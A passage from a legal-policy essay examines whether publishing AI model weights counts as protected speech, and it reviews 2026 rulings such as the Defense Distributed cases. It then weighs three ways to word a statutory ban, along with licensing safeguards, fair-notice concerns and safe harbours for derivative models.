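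The opposing view is that weights are parts of a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, argues that humans neither write weights nor can read them, so weights don't convey a particular message from one person to another. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classes spreading weights as conduct. Rozenshtein uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to explain why an object isn't speech merely because people can learn from it: handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make every padlock speech.

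Paradis replies that nearly all electronic speech, including a song on a CD, is unreadable until a machine decodes it. He is right that unreadability can't settle the question. But a CD decodes into a song that somebody chose to record, whereas M will produce millions of answers that its developer never imagined and may disagree with. Paradis accepts that language models generally don't convey discrete ideas in the way a sentence does, but he argues that the Supreme Court has never required speech to do so and that it protects music without words.

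The functional view seems stronger for a public download of M, because most people would download M to run it. It is weaker for a researcher who sends weights to a colleague so that they can study how the model stores facts. That exchange resembles Bernstein's use of Snuffle. Rozenshtein also allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights as a protest against regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, though he thinks the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

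### Rulings in 2026

As far as public sources show, no American court had ruled by November 2026 on whether publishing model weights is protected speech. The closest ruling concerned files for printing guns. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to distribute digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a firearm, unless the recipient is a licensed manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its complaint in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (opinion by Judge Krause, 2026).

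The panel accepted that "computer code can be covered by the First Amendment", according to a passage quoted by Bearing Arms (2026), but found that the company had not pleaded facts showing that its files were expressive. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* points out that this finding is narrower than a ruling that all such files are unprotected. Under the same approach, M's developer could not rely on the general claim that code is speech. It would have to explain who reads M's weights, what they learn from them, and why a paper about M would not teach them as much.

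The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expressiveness. On September 25, Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court had told New Jersey to respond. If the Court takes the case, its answer could change how likely courts are to protect weights as speech, though M's weights, unlike a gun design, are not a drawing that somebody made.

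Two other rulings concern AI companies' speech but do not address weights. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, a federal judge found that California can probably require developers to publish summaries of their training data, because buyers can use the information to choose between models (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026)). A San Francisco judge ruled that the Trump administration had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. That ruling protected the company's own statements. The Legion LegalTech suit ended before any court ruled on a speech claim.

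### Three ways to word the ban

Since the courts may decide either way, a drafter should choose words that could survive if weights turn out to be speech. Three possible clauses are:

- "No person shall make working weights of a covered model available to the public."
- "No person shall disclose any information about the parameters of a covered model."
- "No person shall publish the weights of a covered model without the regulator's approval."

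The ban on publishing working weights has the best chance of being upheld. It applies to files because of what a computer can do with them, as the order in *Corley* did, and it leaves people free to describe M, criticize it and use it online. A court that followed *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court applied the same standard in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where it upheld a law against a foreign-controlled app because the government's reason, protecting Americans' data from China, had nothing to do with what users said. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, however, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open weights.

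How the law defines a covered model could also change the level of scrutiny. If the law covers a model because it can explain how to make a virus, the regulator has to read the model's answers to determine whether the law applies. Mark and Scher warn that a court might then treat the law as aimed at the content of speech and apply strict scrutiny. A compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, avoids that problem because the regulator can apply it without reading the model's answers. But it would also cover harmless models above the threshold, which makes it harder to argue that the law restricts no more than necessary. A legislature that chooses a compute threshold should therefore collect evidence that models above it are usually dangerous, or exempt those that testing shows to be safe.

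If a court did apply strict scrutiny, Mark and Scher would defend the ban with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups "material support", even when the support was training in peaceful dispute resolution. The comparison has a weakness, because a developer who posts M for everyone isn't coordinating with anyone. The case concerned help coordinated with particular groups, which the Court distinguished from independent speech.

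The ban on disclosing "any information about the parameters" would probably fail because it would make it a crime to report that M has 400 billion weights, to publish a study of its errors, or to tell a journalist that the server holding it has a weak password. A court that finds a law substantially overbroad may refuse to enforce it against anyone, so even a developer who had posted all 800 GB of the weights could escape punishment. An exemption for research artefacts would remove some of the overbreadth, but it is safer to write the prohibition so that it doesn't cover such speech at all.

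A well-intentioned law can still be challenged if it is badly worded. When Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people, xAI sued to block the law. Masnick thinks such apps deserve to be shunned, but in July 2026 he called the ban "ridiculously overbroad."

The government would also struggle to get a court order against someone about to disclose facts about M. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers read that case as requiring "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. A district court did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet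 the standard.

The clause that requires approval is the most flexible because it lets safe models through, but it creates a licensing scheme. The diffusion rule mostly avoided this problem by leaving published weights uncontrolled. A flat ban can also become a licensing scheme through its exemptions. For example, if the law lets M's developer publish a pruned or "unlearned" version once testers confirm that it is harmless, somebody has to grant permission.

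### Safeguards for a licence to publish

Courts are suspicious of speech licences because an official can suppress a work by refusing a licence or never answering the application. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that can make such a scheme constitutional: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal. They add that a content-neutral scheme may not need these safeguards, which slightly overstates the case they rely on, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). There, the Supreme Court excused a neutral permit scheme from the strictest procedures but still required adequate standards and effective judicial review.

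Other 2026 proposals overlap with this list. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for public criteria that specify which capabilities trigger a review and set a severity threshold. The Center for American Progress, responding to what it calls a "de facto AI model licensing system", wants mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and a power for Congress to override a restriction. According to SAN, officials had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and the government was then approving its early customers one by one. Vagle argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections because nobody knows whether weights are speech.

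The safeguards could read:

> The regulator shall decide an application to publish within 60 days and may refuse only under the published criteria. If it refuses, it shall ask a court within 14 days to uphold the refusal, and it bears the burden of proof. The applicant shall not publish the weights until the court has ruled. The court shall rule within 60 days.

The whole process would take at most 134 days. That is long compared with the brief delays courts have allowed for films, but testing a model takes longer than watching a film. Treating the regulator's silence as approval, as many licensing laws do, would be dangerous here because an overworked regulator could allow M's permanent release by missing a deadline. The law could instead let the applicant go straight to court when that happens.

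Some defenders of free speech think that no procedure can make a licensing scheme acceptable. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) objected to the June export order as a prior restraint or licensing system that made government approval "a condition of operating expressive systems". This objection is strong if weights are speech in the way a newspaper is, because a newspaper that needs permission to print is already less free, even if the censor answers within a week. The procedural rules come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors who were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. No court has recognized dangerous weights as another category of unprotected speech.

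Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would answer that hazardous capabilities resemble speech that helps people commit crimes or assists terrorists, which the government may already restrict. They also say a regulator could still violate the Constitution by rejecting every safety certificate unread or by setting standards that no model could meet. Courts would catch a regulator who didn't read the certificates fairly easily. Impossible standards are harder to detect, since a regulator could honestly believe that no model as capable as the one under review is safe to publish.

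### Fair notice for makers of derivatives

Even if weights aren't speech, the developer of a derivative must be able to tell what the law forbids. A recent gun case shows the risk of vague wording. A federal rule treats some unfinished gun parts as firearms if someone can "readily" complete them. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the ATF, which issued the rule, had exceeded its authority under the statute. But in August 2026 a federal judge found key provisions of the rule void for vagueness, according to The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules* (2026). The order protects Defense Distributed and the members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group (TechSpot, *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, 2026).

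An exemption for versions of M whose dangerous abilities others "could not cheaply restore" has the same weakness, because a developer can't know in advance what a judge will consider cheap. Specifying an amount of fine-tuning, as suggested for unlearned versions, gives better notice, especially if the regulator also names the method and the score that counts as failure. The "material help" rule for fragments is also uncertain in borderline cases, but the definition of a derivative by descent is quite clear because it depends only on where the weights came from.

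The hobbyist who unknowingly merges a descendant of M lacks information about the weights' origin, but that does not make the law vague. Under *United States v. Williams* (2008), a law is vague if it is unclear which fact makes someone guilty, not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to establish. An exemption for people who had no reason to suspect the weights' origin would protect the hobbyist. Requiring knowledge also makes a vagueness challenge less likely to succeed, as the Supreme Court noted in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982).

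According to the same opinion, a business can sometimes clear up a doubtful rule by asking the regulator. An advisory ruling procedure would let the hospital submit its version of M, or a description of its planned release, and get a written answer. Export law has a similar procedure, and BIS's regulations allow 14 days for classifying an item and 30 for an advisory opinion. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, goes further. The Justice Department must answer within 30 days, and a company that follows a favourable opinion is presumed to have complied.

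A ruling about weights should protect the applicant even if the regulator later changes its mind. If a researcher finds a way a year later to restore the model's dangerous ability, the regulator could stop further distribution without punishing the original release. The regulator should also publish its rulings, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Asking for a ruling must remain voluntary, because if every cautious company waits for one before it publishes, the advisory service becomes a licensing scheme without the safeguards.

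Safe harbours would spare most people from asking for a ruling. A regulator could announce, for example, that a publisher is safe if it releases less than 0.1% of a covered model's weights in total and isn't knowingly helping to complete a working copy. For M, that allows 400 million weights, far more than any figure in a paper needs. An embedding table with 2.1 billion weights would fall outside the safe harbour, so its publisher would have to rely on the general definition or ask for a ruling. The law should say expressly that a release outside the safe harbour isn't illegal for that reason alone, or officials may start treating 0.1% as the limit.
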